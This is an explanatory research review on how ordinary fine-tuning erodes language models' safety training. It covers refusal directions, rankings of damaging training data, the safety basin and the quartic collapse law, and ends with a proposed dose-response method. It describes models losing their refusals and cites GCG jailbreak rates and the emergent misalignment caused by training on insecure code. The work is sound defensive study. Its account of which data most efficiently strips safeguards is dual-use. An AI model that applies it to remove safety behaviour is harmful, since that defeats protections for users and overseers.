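The researchers then used the compliance direction to rank training examples. For each example, they estimated how much further the customer's answer lies along this direction than the model's own answer would. To save computation, they used the activation at the end of the prompt in place of one from the model's own answer. Layer-Aware Representation Filtering (LARF), a 2025 method from Li and colleagues, ranks examples similarly. It averages the activations for harmful answers and, separately, for refusals of the same requests, then scores each example by its cosine similarity to the first average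 minus its similarity to the second.

Both methods use a single layer. Li and colleagues chose it by scaling each layer's weights up and down by 10% or 20% and counting how often the model refused 110 harmless requests that contain dangerous-sounding verbs, such as "kill time". In Llama 3, weakening layer 13 greatly reduced refusals and strengthening it greatly increased them. They chose layer 13 for both Llama 3 and Llama 3.1, and layer 18 for Qwen2.5. *DataShield* uses the layer where complying and refusing answers separate most cleanly, which is layer 14 for both Llama models and layer 19 for Qwen2.5. The close agreement between two quite different tests is reassuring.

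Both teams fine-tuned models on the 1,000 highest-ranked examples, the 1,000 lowest-ranked and 1,000 random ones. The table shows the percentage of answers to DirectHarm requests that Llama Guard 3 flagged. The original models' rates ranged from 9.25% to 13.25%.

| Model and data | DataShield: top | Random | Bottom | LARF: top | Random | Bottom |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B, Alpaca | 63.75 | 36.75 | 1.50 | 52.00 | 25.00 | 0.75 |
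| Llama 3 8B, Dolly | 91.00 | 37.00 | 2.00 | 79.25 | 55.25 | 7.50 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, Alpaca | 47.00 | 26.25 | 0.75 | 49.50 | 22.50 | 0.25 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, Dolly | 84.75 | 21.50 | 3.25 | 84.00 | 54.00 | 3.75 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, Alpaca | 45.50 | 26.25 | 0.00 | 44.50 | 27.50 | 0.25 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, Dolly | 83.50 | 26.75 | 10.20 | 83.75 | 50.50 | 9.50 |

The gaps are very large for files with the same number of examples, and most of the bottom files left the model with a lower flagged rate than it had before fine-tuning. But the files differed in length. In LARF's ranking of Dolly for Llama 3, the top answers averaged 320 tokens and the bottom ones 14, so the top file had about 23 times as many answer tokens. A model that learns to reply in a dozen words may also give less harmful detail without refusing more often.

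*From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* tested the effect of length by sorting Dolly's examples by answer length and fine-tuning Qwen3-8B on five groups of 1,000. The harmful rate did not consistently rise or fall with length, but it was lowest (1.82%) for the group whose answers averaged about three tokens. Length may therefore help explain why the bottom files look so safe, but not why the top files do so much damage.

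The top Dolly examples in *DataShield* also include many brainstorming requests and open questions, while the bottom ones are mostly classification, information extraction and questions about a supplied passage. Some top examples are barely benign, such as a request for a way to fake a fever and skip school, paired with a working answer.

Removing the top-ranked examples from a larger file helped less than the table might suggest. *DataShield* removed the top 20% of 10,000 Dolly examples, and Llama 3.1's flagged rate after fine-tuning fell from 80.5% to 47.0%, still far above the 11.0% before fine-tuning. With Alpaca, it fell from 61.75% to 32.5%. Either the ranking missed many damaging examples or the remaining 80% could cause much of the damage on its own.

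Li and colleagues tested their filter, LARF, on medical questions with larger models than most studies use. Compared with removing examples at random, LARF reduced the share of fully harmful answers from 26.25% to 20.25% for a 72-billion-parameter Qwen model, but only from 56.5% to 55.75% for a 70-billion-parameter Llama model. *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* reports that LARF also failed on Llama 2. When LARF sorted Dolly examples into five groups by risk, the group ranked riskiest led to a harmful rate of 1.3%, compared with 15.8% for the middle group.

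### Whether the refusal direction itself moves

Refusals could decline because harmful requests no longer produce activations along the refusal direction, or because the direction itself has changed. *RefusalGuard* (2026) treats these as separate mechanisms. The first produces smaller projections onto the original direction. To detect the second, researchers have to extract the direction again after fine-tuning and compare it with the original.

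Du and colleagues made this comparison while fine-tuning Llama 2, Llama 3 and Qwen2 models for ten epochs on a mixture of reasoning problems and general dialogue. In all three, the refusal direction kept drifting from its original orientation. It drifted most during the first epoch, and the drift was strong in the layers near the output.

Some of that movement may be measurement error. *Beyond Surface Alignment* also tried to re-extract the direction during fine-tuning, but found the result very unstable and unlikely to pass both tests, and used a fixed direction from before fine-tuning instead. Chhabra and colleagues found that the original direction also worked better for repairing a fine-tuned model, which suggests the model still responds to it.

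### Danger and safety directions in the weights

The weights of a model also form a vector, with billions of entries. *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring*, published in May 2026, defines two directions in this space by fine-tuning copies of the original model θ₀. For the danger direction, the researchers trained a copy on 3,000 harmful examples. For the safety direction, they trained another with DPO on 10,000 pairs of safer and less safe answers. Each direction V is the trained copy's weights minus θ₀. The drift along V after t steps of ordinary fine-tuning is

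$$p(t) = (\theta_t - \theta_0)\cdot\frac{V}{\lVert V\rVert}$$

The researchers checked the directions by adding multiples of them to the original weights. Moving further along the danger direction made Qwen3-8B, Llama 3.1 8B and Llama 2 7B steadily less safe. Moving along the safety direction made Qwen3-8B and Llama 3.1 8B safer, but did not consistently make Llama 2 7B safer, as it was already very safe.

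They then fine-tuned Qwen3-8B with LoRA on 5,000 Dolly examples for ten epochs, or 6,250 steps, at a low learning rate of 0.000005. A reward model scored the safety of its answers. Higher scores mean safer answers, but they are not refusal rates. As drift along the danger direction rose from 0 to 6.0, the safety score fell only from about 5 to 4. The drift then slowed, but the score fell below 1. Drift along the safety direction stayed near zero throughout.

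Llama 2 also lost safety slowly and then quickly when fine-tuned on either Dolly or Alpaca. Llama 3.1 followed the same pattern on Dolly but declined more evenly on Alpaca, so the pattern is common but not universal.

The same study provides one of the few direct comparisons of dataset sizes. The researchers fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on sets of 3,000 to 50,000 Alpaca examples. With nearly 17 times as much data, final drift along the danger direction grew by only half, from about 8 to 12, but the safety score fell sharply, from 3.8 to −0.3. Because the number of epochs and the batch size were fixed, the largest set also took nearly 17 times as many training steps as the smallest, so the comparison can't separate the effect of more examples from that of more training.

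Drift along the danger direction may not be specific to danger. The researchers built the direction by supervised training on questions and answers, and they used the same method, batch size, learning rate and number of epochs for the benign runs. Both kinds of run may teach the model a similar answer format, which would produce some overlap even if the format had nothing to do with safety. The steering test shows that the danger direction as a whole is harmful, but it doesn't show whether the part shared with benign fine-tuning is harmful. A third direction, from training on harmless answers or on refusals, would help separate changes in answer format from changes in safety.

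The directions can nevertheless predict which examples weaken safety training. The researchers' score, Sample-Level Quantification of Safety Degradation (SQSD), measures how far one training step on an example would move the weights along the danger direction, minus how far it would move them along the safety direction. They sampled five groups of 1,000 Dolly examples, ordered from the highest scores to the lowest. After fine-tuning on each group, Qwen3-8B gave harmful answers to 71.3%, 29.5%, 10.2%, 7.3% and 2.6% of requests, respectively. The rate fell from each group to the next in 10 of 12 combinations of model, dataset and danger direction.

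Scores from the 8-billion-parameter Qwen model also ranked the groups correctly for a 32-billion-parameter one, where the rates ranged from 28.9% down to 2.0%. But SQSD needs a starting point where small weight changes strongly affect safety, usually a checkpoint near the end of a trial fine-tuning run. When the most sensitive checkpoint gave inconsistent predictions, the researchers sometimes chose another. The published results therefore probably overstate how well SQSD would work on a new model.

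### The safety basin

The two phases in the Qwen run resemble a pattern that *Navigating the Safety Landscape* (2024) named the safety basin. The paper tested aligned models after moving their weights different distances in random directions. Safety stayed the same within a certain distance and then collapsed abruptly. Larger models had wider basins. General ability, by contrast, typically declines gradually during fine-tuning, according to *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection*.

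*Unveiling the Basin-Like Loss Landscape in Large Language Models* (2025) illustrates the flat interior by adding random noise with a standard deviation of 0.01 to the weights of Qwen2.5-7B. The noise was large enough to change the wording of the answers, but their intent stayed the same.

A basin can be wider in some directions than in others. *AsFT* (2025) found that a model stays safe under much larger weight changes along its alignment direction (the aligned weights minus the unaligned ones) than along a harmful direction. The two directions were nearly at right angles, with a cosine similarity of about 0.0001. Becoming harmful is therefore not simply the reverse of becoming aligned, which may help explain why the Qwen model could lose its safety without moving along the safety direction.

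In this picture, the Qwen model crossed the interior of the basin in the first 6.0 units of drift and went over the edge as it drifted further. But the interior was not completely flat, since the model lost a point of safety there. Random directions also provide little evidence about the distance to the edge along the fine-tuning path.

### Why random updates should be harmless

In February 2026, Springer, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse*, proposed a mathematical explanation for why benign fine-tuning leaves the safe region. They measure the loss of safety by the KL divergence between the original and fine-tuned models' answers to a set of safety prompts, and assume that the original model answers those prompts ideally. For a small change Δθ in the weights, the divergence is approximately

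$$\text{safety loss} \approx \tfrac{1}{2}\,\Delta\theta^{\top} F\,\Delta\theta$$

F is the Fisher information matrix, which measures how much a small weight change in each direction changes the output probabilities. Directions where this effect is large are called sensitive.

If a model has n weights and an update of length η points in a random direction, the average safety loss is

$$\frac{\eta^2}{2n}\,\mathrm{Tr}(F)$$

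where Tr(F) adds up the sensitivities of all the directions. Dividing by n makes the result tiny if only a few directions are sensitive. Suppose that 1,000 directions matter in a model with 7 billion weights. On average, a random update puts only about one seven-millionth of its squared length into them. This agrees with the noise experiments, in which small random changes left safety intact.

Fine-tuning updates aren't random, however. They follow the gradient of a particular task, and that gradient changes as the weights move.

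### The three conditions and the fourth power

Springer and colleagues define an Alignment Instability Condition with three parts:

- Low-rank sensitivity: nearly all the sensitivity lies in a small number of directions.
- Initial orthogonality: the first fine-tuning gradient has almost no component in those directions.
- Curvature coupling: as the weights move, the gradient turns towards the sensitive directions, with a strength of at least γ.

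A model with two weights, a and b, shows how the third condition works. Let the task loss be −a − ab and the safety loss ½b², with both weights starting at 0. At first, changing b does not affect the task loss, so training increases only a. Once a is above 0, increasing b also lowers the task loss, so b begins to grow. After a short training time t, a is about t and b is about t²/2, so the safety loss is about t⁴/8. Doubling t from 0.1 to 0.2 therefore multiplies the safety loss by 16, from 0.0000125 to 0.0002.

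The general argument has the same steps. Let g be the first gradient of the fine-tuning loss and H the matrix of its second derivatives. For a short run of very small steps,

$$\theta(t)-\theta_0 \approx -t\,g + \frac{t^2}{2}\,Hg$$

The first term contributes almost nothing in the sensitive directions, because g is nearly at right angles to them. The second term contributes at least γt²/2, with each direction weighted by its sensitivity. Since the safety loss is half the square of this weighted drift,

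$$\text{safety loss} \gtrsim \frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{\gamma t^2}{2}\right)^2 = \frac{\gamma^2 t^4}{8}$$

For plain gradient descent, t is the learning rate times the number of steps. Doubling either one multiplies the bound by 16, and tripling it multiplies the bound by 81.

The safety loss grows as t⁴ only if the gradient starts nearly at right angles to the sensitive directions. If the gradient points partly along them from the first step, drift grows in proportion to t and the safety loss in proportion to t², which is faster early in training. This faster growth probably applies to examples that researchers have selected because their gradients resemble those of harmful answers.

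### What the theory leaves untested

The quartic law is a lower bound on the KL divergence early in training, so it is hard to use to predict refusals. Suppose the original model has a 99% probability of refusing a harmful request and a 1% probability of complying. If fine-tuning lowers the probability of refusal to 60%, the KL divergence is about 0.46, but a model that always gives its most probable answer still refuses. At 40%, the divergence is about 0.86 and the model complies. A smooth rise in divergence can therefore look like a sudden drop in refusals on a test that counts them, which may partly explain why the basin appears to have a sharp edge.

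The proof also has a gap. The full lower bound subtracts an error term that can be as large as a multiple of t³, but the last step drops it. For small t, t³ is larger than t⁴ (0.001 versus 0.0001 at t = 0.1), so unless the error term is unusually small, the bound could be negative and guarantee nothing. The error term is absent in the two-weight example, but the proof doesn't show that it is absent in a language model.

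The experiments test the first condition and a related measure of overlap, but not the exponent. To check for low-rank sensitivity, Springer and colleagues estimated F for each weight matrix from 100 safe answers and found that a few directions dominated. Some of this concentration is due to the sample size, because a matrix built from 100 gradients can have at most 100 sensitive directions.

The team then computed an overlap score, Δθᵀ F Δθ, from the weight changes after fine-tuning on seven datasets. Every dataset except SAMSum had 100 examples. Gemini 2.5 Flash rated the models' answers to AdvBench on the harmfulness scale from 1 to 5. Before fine-tuning, Qwen3-1.7B scored 1.24 and Llama-3.2-3B scored 1.11.

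| Training data | Llama, full | Qwen, full | Llama, LoRA | Qwen, LoRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAMSum dialogue summaries | 1.77 | 2.15 | 1.10 | 2.07 |
| Random Alpaca examples | 1.76 | 2.92 | 1.31 | 2.68 |
| Random GSM8K problems | 1.38 | 3.42 | 1.10 | 3.63 |
| He and colleagues' Alpaca selection | 3.70 | 3.68 | 1.18 | 3.15 |
| Risky financial advice | 3.82 | 3.78 | 4.71 | 3.94 |
| Bad medical advice | 3.65 | 3.86 | 2.46 | 3.92 |
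| Openly harmful answers | 4.51 | 3.98 | 4.89 | 4.55 |

With full fine-tuning, the overlap score was higher for the openly harmful data and the two sets of bad medical and financial advice than for the ordinary datasets. But the bad advice is not benign in content. Only one harmless dataset, He and colleagues' selection from Alpaca, did severe damage to Llama, and its overlap score was not clearly higher than the others'. The score therefore failed to explain why this harmless dataset did so much more damage than the others.

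Under LoRA, the method most customers would use, overlap did not clearly predict harmfulness. Springer and colleagues suggest that LoRA introduces new dominant directions into the weights, which makes the original F a poor predictor. The table is also evidence against their claim that damage is inevitable, since LoRA training on dialogue summaries or maths changed Llama's score by at most 0.01.

### Cause or accompaniment

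Drift could cause alignment erosion, or it could be a side effect of the training that does. Steering experiments give some evidence that drift is a cause. Adding the danger direction to a model's weights makes it less safe, and removing the refusal direction from its activations makes it answer harmful requests. These changes are enough to weaken safety, but ordinary fine-tuning may weaken it in a different way.

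Du and colleagues come closer by restricting the drift during fine-tuning. They add a penalty to the training loss whenever an answer token's projection onto the original refusal direction changes:

$$L = L_{\text{task}} + \alpha \sum_{\text{layers, tokens}} \left|\hat r\cdot x_t - \hat r\cdot x_0\right|$$

Here x₀ is the token's activation in the original model, x_t is its activation during training, and r̂ is the unit refusal direction. With α at 0.1 or 0.2, the refusal direction drifted less, and the model kept more of its safety without performing worse on the task. Setting α at 1 or 2 protected safety further but reduced the gains on the task. The team got better results by applying a strong penalty early in training, when drift is fastest, and adding 1,000 safety examples.

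This is the best evidence that drift in the activations helps weaken safety training. The penalty might still work partly by slowing learning in general, especially at the higher settings. Applying an equally strong penalty to a random direction would test that.

Chhabra and colleagues instead tried to repair a model after fine-tuning. They altered the weights W of one layer in a medical version of Llama 2 to strengthen its output along a refusal direction r:

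$$W' = W + \alpha\, r\, r^{\top} W$$

GCG, the automated jailbreak, succeeded 31% of the time before this change. Using the original model's refusal direction cut the rate to 4%, while the direction re-extracted from the medical model cut it only to 25%. But the medical model already refused all the plain harmful requests in that test, so the experiment shows improved resistance to jailbreaks rather than a recovery of lost refusals. The team's complete method restricts the change to the part of the output most active on harmful requests, and they report that it improved refusals in several medical, legal and financial models with little increase in wrong refusals. These gains don't show what weakened the models, because strengthening refusal could help regardless of the cause.

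A more direct test would be to take a model that refuses less often after benign fine-tuning and subtract only its drift along the danger direction. If refusals returned while task accuracy stayed the same, that drift would be a likely cause of the loss. Subtracting an equal amount of drift in a random direction would serve as a control.

Other findings suggest that the total amount of drift is not the cause. Training in some languages changed compliance more than training in English did, but caused a smaller internal shift. Li and colleagues found that training Qwen2.5 on the lowest-ranked examples moved its activations well away from the original model's without making it less safe. *Safety Subspaces are Not Linearly Distinct* (2025) cites studies in which freezing the weights most associated with safety did not prevent the loss of safety, which suggests that those few weights do not hold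 all of it.

### The shape of the curve

The theories and experiments differ on when most of the damage happens. The safety basin, the Qwen run and the quartic law all suggest that safety is lost slowly at first and then faster. The elasticity argument predicts a fast initial loss that levels off. The results from He and colleagues look more like the second pattern, since their selected examples did most of their damage in the first five steps.

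The findings disagree partly because the basin relates safety to how far the weights have moved, whereas the quartic law relates it to training time. If the weights move quickly at first and then slow down, a model could leave the basin within a few large steps, and a test after the first epoch would show an immediate collapse. The Qwen run used a very low learning rate, which may be why the slow phase was visible at all.

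The quartic law still fits that run poorly. It requires movement into the sensitive directions to start near zero and accelerate, but drift along the danger direction was fastest at the start and then slowed. This doesn't contradict the law, because the danger direction and the sensitive directions aren't identical. But it suggests that the Qwen model's first updates already moved it partly into the sensitive directions, in which case the safety loss would initially grow with t² instead of t⁴.

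None of these accounts explains why flagged answers became less common after the first epoch or two in the National Research Council study. The quartic law covers only the beginning of training, and under the basin account, a model that had left the basin would have to re-enter it.

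## How to measure a dose-response curve for safety loss

Researchers disagree about when fine-tuning does most of its damage to safety training, partly because few of them have tested enough doses to see the shape of the dose-response curve. This curve gives the expected harmful compliance rate after any amount of one kind of data, including amounts nobody tested. Toxicologists have a standard method for fitting such curves and using them to estimate a tolerable dose, and most of it applies to fine-tuning.

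### Why existing results don't make a curve

Guo and colleagues ran the closest thing to a dose series for ordinary data, fine-tuning Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B on 100, 500, 1,000 and 5,000 examples from Alpaca and Dolly. The table gives results for the smallest and largest Alpaca samples, averaged over two seeds. Compliance is the percentage of answers to HEx-PHI requests that GPT-4o mini judged unsafe. MMLU is a multiple-choice knowledge exam on which guessing scores about 25%.

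| Model and method | Compliance: before | 100 | 5,000 | MMLU: before | 100 | 5,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, full | 6.2 | 75.4 | 71.2 | 68.6 | 55.0 | 28.0 |
| Llama, LoRA | 6.2 | 2.4 | 44.8 | 68.6 | 68.2 | 65.3 |
| Qwen, full | 7.3 | 63.6 | 57.9 | 74.3 | 69.7 | 50.6 |
| Qwen, LoRA | 7.3 | 4.5 | 9.1 | 74.3 | 74.2 | 71.7 |

Every run lasted five epochs, so runs with more examples also took more steps. Full fine-tuning took 25 steps on 100 examples and 1,250 steps on 5,000. The rise in Llama's compliance under LoRA could therefore come from the greater variety of examples, the extra steps, or both.

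With full fine-tuning, nearly all of the rise happened somewhere below 100 examples, where Guo and colleagues did not test. The US Environmental Protection Agency's *Benchmark Dose Technical Guidance* (2012) warns toxicologists that with data like this, where every dosed group responds about equally, the dose of interest may be just below the lowest one tested or orders of magnitude lower. The only real solution is to test smaller doses.

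The LoRA results for Llama are more useful, but the estimated dose still depends on the assumed shape of the curve. Suppose someone has only the two end points and wants to estimate the dose at which compliance reaches 11.2%, five percentage points above the original model. Linear interpolation gives about 1,120 examples, while interpolation on a logarithmic scale of examples gives about 225.

### The benchmark dose

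Toxicologists traditionally looked for the highest tested dose with no observed adverse effect. The European Food Safety Authority (EFSA) now prefers the benchmark dose approach, which More, Bampidis and colleagues (2022) describe in *Guidance on the use of the benchmark dose approach in risk assessment*. Their main objection to the older method is that a study with few animals or noisy measurements often misses a real effect, so it tends to give a higher "safe" dose than a careful study would.

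Fine-tuning studies that report thresholds have a similar weakness. For example, *How Much of Your Data Can Suck?* (2025) found that GPT-4o deteriorated sharply when 10% of its training data was incorrect, and put the limit of tolerable noise at 10% to 25%. Harm could begin anywhere below the smallest share the researchers tested. The OpenAI team's thresholds for emergent misalignment also depend on the shares it chose to test.

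In the newer method, the analyst first decides how much harm is worth worrying about, which is called the benchmark response. The analyst then fits a curve to the results from all the dose groups, including an untreated control group. The benchmark dose is the dose at which the curve reaches the benchmark response. Because the data are noisy, the analyst also computes a lower bound on the benchmark dose, usually with 95% confidence. Risk assessors normally use this lower bound as their starting point. A noisier study gives a lower bound further below the benchmark dose, which leads to more caution.

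More and colleagues recommend fitting several curves and averaging them, with more weight on those that fit better. One of them is the Hill curve, which rises and then levels off. In slightly rearranged form, it is

$$p(d) = a\left[1 + (c-1)\,\frac{d^{h}}{b + d^{h}}\right]$$

where d is the dose, a is the response without any dose, c is the ratio of the maximum response to a, b controls how large a dose it takes to produce the effect, and h controls the steepness. EFSA's curves for yes-or-no outcomes, such as whether an animal develops a tumour, all rise to 100% at very high doses. Harmful compliance often levels off well below that, so the version above, which EFSA uses for continuous measurements, suits it better. Each training run then contributes one measurement, its compliance rate.

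This curve has four unknown constants. The EPA advises testing at least as many dose groups as there are constants, but most fine-tuning studies compare two or three doses.

EPA most often uses benchmark responses of 1%, 5% or 10%, and recommends always reporting the 10% figure for yes-or-no outcomes so that people can compare substances. These percentages usually refer to extra risk, which counts only subjects that would not have responded anyway:

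$$\text{extra risk} = \frac{p(d) - p(0)}{1 - p(0)}$$

Additional risk is the difference p(d) − p(0). Extra risk divides that difference by 1 − p(0). The two are almost the same for a model that starts with 2% compliance, where 5% extra risk is a rise of 4.9 percentage points. For a model that starts at 27%, 5% extra risk is a rise of only 3.65 points.

### A worked example

The following numbers are invented. Suppose that a model's harmful compliance rate, in per cent, after fine-tuning on d ordinary examples is

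$$p(d) = 2 + \frac{33\,d}{d + 5{,}000}$$

This is a Hill curve that starts at 2%, levels off at 35% and reaches half of its total rise at 5,000 examples. If the benchmark response is a rise of five points, the benchmark dose is the solution of

$$\frac{33\,d}{d+5{,}000} = 5 \quad\Rightarrow\quad d = \frac{25{,}000}{28} \approx 893$$

With 5% extra risk instead of five points, the answer is about 872.

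A riskier kind of data might follow the curve 2 + 68d/(d + 50). The same five-point rise would then take 250/63 ≈ 4 examples. Fine-tuning on 500 examples would lead to 5.0% compliance if the data were ordinary and 63.8% if they were the riskier kind, even if a content filter passed both files.

If the fitted curve for the ordinary data has a standard error of one point in this region, then with 95% confidence the true rate is at most 1.645 points above the curve. A rough lower bound on the tolerable dose is the dose at which the fitted rise is 5 − 1.645 = 3.355 points, or about 566 examples. With a standard error of 3.8 points, the margin would be 6.3 points, which is more than the permitted rise of 5 points. The lower bound would then be zero, and the experiment would not show that any dose is tolerable.

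### Separating examples, steps and content

The number of training steps is T = nE/B, where n is the number of distinct examples, E is the number of epochs and B is the batch size. An experiment therefore can't change n while keeping the other three fixed, but it can vary them in different combinations. The design below uses a batch size of 20 throughout. The share of high-risk examples is the share with top-ranked risk scores.

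| What varies | Distinct examples | Update steps | Epochs | High-risk share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Examples | 50, 250, 1,000, 5,000 | 250 | 100, 20, 5, 1 | As in the dataset |
| Steps | 1,000 | 50, 100, 250, 500 | 1, 2, 5, 10 | As in the dataset |
| Content | 1,000 | 250 | 5 | 0%, 1%, 5%, 20%, 50%, 100% |

If steps alone caused the damage, compliance would stay level along the first row and rise along the second. A rise along the first row would suggest that variety matters, perhaps because a larger sample includes more kinds of damaging example, while a fall would suggest that repetition does harm. The third row shows how much the content changes the result when the amount of training is fixed.

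Each run needs a new random sample of examples, because otherwise the curve describes only one particular sample. To save money, a team can take the results for 50, 100 and 250 steps from checkpoints of the 500-step run, provided the learning rate is constant. Many recipes lower the learning rate towards the end of training, so a checkpoint from the middle of a long run differs from the end of a short one. The checkpoints also share a random seed, so the analysis should count them as one run, not several independent ones.

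The learning rate must stay the same in every run. When *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on Dolly examples from five levels of risk, lower learning rates weakened safety less. So a benchmark dose of 893 examples at one rate could be several thousand at a lower one.

In the third row, high-risk examples should replace ordinary ones so that the total stays at 1,000. The low-risk examples should also be tested on their own, because they can still weaken safety training, so a mixture with no high-risk examples is not necessarily a zero dose. On Llama 2, the 100 Alpaca examples with the lowest gradient scores led to only 3.8% compliance. But when Guo and colleagues applied a similar score to Llama 3.1, the 100 lowest-ranked examples led to 52.7% compliance, compared with 76.2% for 100 random examples.

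The unmodified model is the natural control, but it has had neither the customer's data nor any extra training, so comparing it with the fine-tuned models can't separate the effects of the two. Animal studies deal with this problem by giving some animals the carrier liquid without the test substance. The equivalent here is a model trained for the same number of steps on its own answers, as in Fraser and colleagues' experiment. The difference in safety between the two controls would measure how much damage comes from training itself.

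Choosing doses well can matter more than repeating each one. EPA describes a simulation of animal studies in which the most precise results came from designs with two doses that clearly had an effect, one of them producing a response near the benchmark. With these designs, increasing the number of litters per group from 10 to 20 made almost no difference. The worst results came from designs in which only one dose had an effect and that effect was far above the benchmark response. A small pilot study over a wide range, such as 5, 50, 500 and 5,000 examples, would help show where to place the doses.

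### How many training runs it takes

Testing a model on more requests makes its own compliance rate more precise. With 520 test requests and a true rate of 5%, the standard error is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.05 \times 0.95}{520}} \approx 0.0096$$

or about one percentage point. That figure describes one fine-tuned model. The curve, however, describes what happens on average when someone fine-tunes on a given amount of data, and different runs can produce very different models.

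He and colleagues give one of the few measurements of this variation. Their five runs on 100 random Alpaca examples had an average rate of 13.0% and a standard deviation of 8.6 points. With 520 requests, chance in the test accounts for a standard deviation of only about 1.5 points at that rate, or 3% of the variance. Doubling the number of requests would lower the total standard deviation from 8.6 to about 8.5. Reducing the standard error of the average to one point would instead take

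$$\left(\frac{8.6}{1}\right)^2 \approx 74 \text{ training runs}$$

for a single dose. Detecting a five-point rise over the original model is easier. It takes about 19 runs for an 80% chance of success with a one-sided test at the 5% level. At 19 runs for each of the 13 combinations that differ only in the varied quantity or share, the design above would need about 250 runs for one model and one kind of data.

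These estimates are uncertain because five runs are too few to pin down a standard deviation. If the rates were normally distributed, the true standard deviation could plausibly be anywhere from about 5 to 25 points, so a one-point standard error could take roughly 27 to 610 runs. The variation may be smaller where compliance is low, which is where the benchmark dose usually lies. For the low-scoring Alpaca examples, with an average rate of 3.8%, the standard deviation was only 1.3 points, so two runs would be enough for the same precision. A pilot study should measure the variation near the benchmark response before anyone decides how many runs to do.

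Toxicologists face the same problem when they expose pregnant animals to a substance. Pups from one litter resemble each other, so 200 pups from 20 litters are not 200 independent results. The EPA considers it more rigorous to analyse the proportion of affected pups in each litter. Here, each fine-tuned model is like a litter and its answers are like the pups, so a study that pools 520 answers from each of two runs has two independent measurements, not 1,040.

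### Fitted laws of forgetting

Researchers have fitted curves of this kind to forgetting in general, but apparently not to refusals after benign fine-tuning. Kalajdzievski (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Forgetting When Fine-Tuning Large Language Models*, fine-tuned the chat version of Llama 2 7B with LoRA at six ranks from 8 to 256. One dataset was OpenOrca, a collection of instructions, and the other was recent news articles. Forgetting was the cross-entropy between the fine-tuned model's predictions and the original model's on Wikipedia text, a measure closely related to KL divergence. The fitted law was

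$$F(P,N) = s - k\left[\left(\frac{a}{P}\right)^{\alpha} + \left(\frac{b}{N}\right)^{\beta}\right]^{\rho}$$

where P is the number of trained parameters, N is the number of update steps, and the other letters are constants. More steps shrink the second term in the brackets, so forgetting rises towards a ceiling that depends on P. The law explained 96.0% of the variation for OpenOrca and 97.7% for the news articles. Successive points in a training run are closely related, so these figures make the fit look better than the same figures from independent runs would.

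Each step used new examples, so this law can't separate the effect of more steps from the effect of more examples either. It also covers only steps 50 to 260, because Kalajdzievski discarded the warm-up period. Guo and colleagues' full fine-tuning on 100 examples had ended by step 25, and by then the model had mostly stopped refusing.

Bethune, Grangier and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws for Forgetting during Finetuning with Pretraining Data Injection*, carried out a much larger study at Apple. They trained five models of 41 million to 1.27 billion parameters, then fine-tuned them on five amounts of text from each of 12 domains, mixing in between 0% and 5% of pre-training data. That made 1,500 runs. Their measure of forgetting was the loss on pre-training data after fine-tuning:

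$$L = L_0 + A\,\frac{D^{\beta}}{\big((1 + Bp)\,N\big)^{\alpha}} + E$$

Here L₀ is the loss before fine-tuning, D is the number of distinct fine-tuning tokens, p is the share of pre-training data, and N is now the number of model parameters. The constants A, B, E, α and β depend on the domain. The predicted loss typically differed from the measured loss by about half a per cent.

The exponent β shows how quickly forgetting grows with the amount of fine-tuning data. Ten times as much data multiplies the middle term by 1.26 for Wikipedia text (β = 0.10) and by 2.75 for mathematics (β = 0.44). Bethune and colleagues note that Wikipedia resembles the pre-training data and the mathematics doesn't, so the effect of adding data depends on how much it differs from the pre-training data. Mixing in just 1% pre-training data when fine-tuning on computer code, where B = 1,512 and α = 0.61, divides the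 middle term by about 5.4.

This law is a good model for the form a safety curve might take, since it combines the amount and kind of data and the size of the model in one formula. It is less reliable at small doses. The constant E is about 0.05 or 0.06 in nearly every domain, so the formula predicts some forgetting even with no fine-tuning data. The smallest dose in the study was 300,000 tokens, which could be several thousand short instructions. Bethune and colleagues also took each result from the checkpoint that did best on the new domain, so the number of training steps was not fixed.

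Measuring general forgetting is no substitute for measuring the loss of refusals. Kalajdzievski read the answers to 50 AdvBench requests and found that the original model refused 32, the model fine-tuned on news 24 and the model fine-tuned on OpenOrca 16. But on a test of science reasoning, the news model deteriorated far more than the OpenOrca model. The refusal figures come from one run per dataset. The original model's refusal rate of 64% is also oddly low, since He and colleagues found that the same model gave no fully harmful answers to 520 AdvBench requests. Still, neither fine-tuned model refused any request that the original had answered.

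### When the method fails

More and colleagues say that other fields could use the benchmark dose as long as the response only rises, or only falls, as the dose increases. Safety loss sometimes does not meet this condition. In the National Research Council study, flagged answers became less common after the first epoch or two, and in one experiment by Wang and colleagues, compliance rose early in training and had largely fallen back by step 300. A curve that rises and falls can cross the benchmark response twice, and a fitted Hill curve would not show this. One solution is to plot, for each dose d, the highest average compliance at any dose up to d, because this maximum can never fall as d increases. Random variation would push the maximum up a little, so the resulting benchmark dose would tend to be slightly too low, which is the safer error.

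Compliance may sometimes fall because fine-tuning has damaged the model's general ability. After full fine-tuning on 5,000 examples, Llama 3.1 scored 28.0 on MMLU, barely better than guessing. Its compliance rate was 71.2%, slightly lower than after 100 examples, perhaps only because it could no longer give competent answers. EFSA's guidance discusses how to handle distorting effects at high doses, and a safety study could exclude doses at which the model fails a test of coherence or general ability.

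If safety holds up to some dose and then suddenly collapses, as in the two-phase pattern, a smooth curve will fit badly near that point. EPA notes that the data may still bracket the benchmark dose if two neighbouring doses fall on either side of the collapse, so closely spaced doses help.

The average can also hide a collapse that happens in only some runs. Suppose, in another invented case, that each run either stays at 2% compliance or jumps to 70%. When about one run in 14 collapses, the average rises by five points to 7%, although no individual model has 7% compliance. Someone who will deploy a single fine-tuned model needs to know the probability of a collapse, not the average. Estimating that probability takes many runs. Even if none of 59 runs collapsed, the true probability could be as high as 5% at the 95% confidence level.

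A total dose also doesn't account for the order of the data. In the OpenAI experiments on insecure code, Wang and colleagues found that fine-tuning on 200 benign examples afterwards fully suppressed the misalignment. Guo and colleagues reduced compliance to 0% with ten safety examples after fine-tuning on 100 benign ones, and with 50 after fine-tuning on 5,000. Two files containing the same examples in a different order could therefore produce models that differ in safety, especially if training makes only one pass through each file. The design above should shuffle the data, and its results would then apply only to shuffled data.

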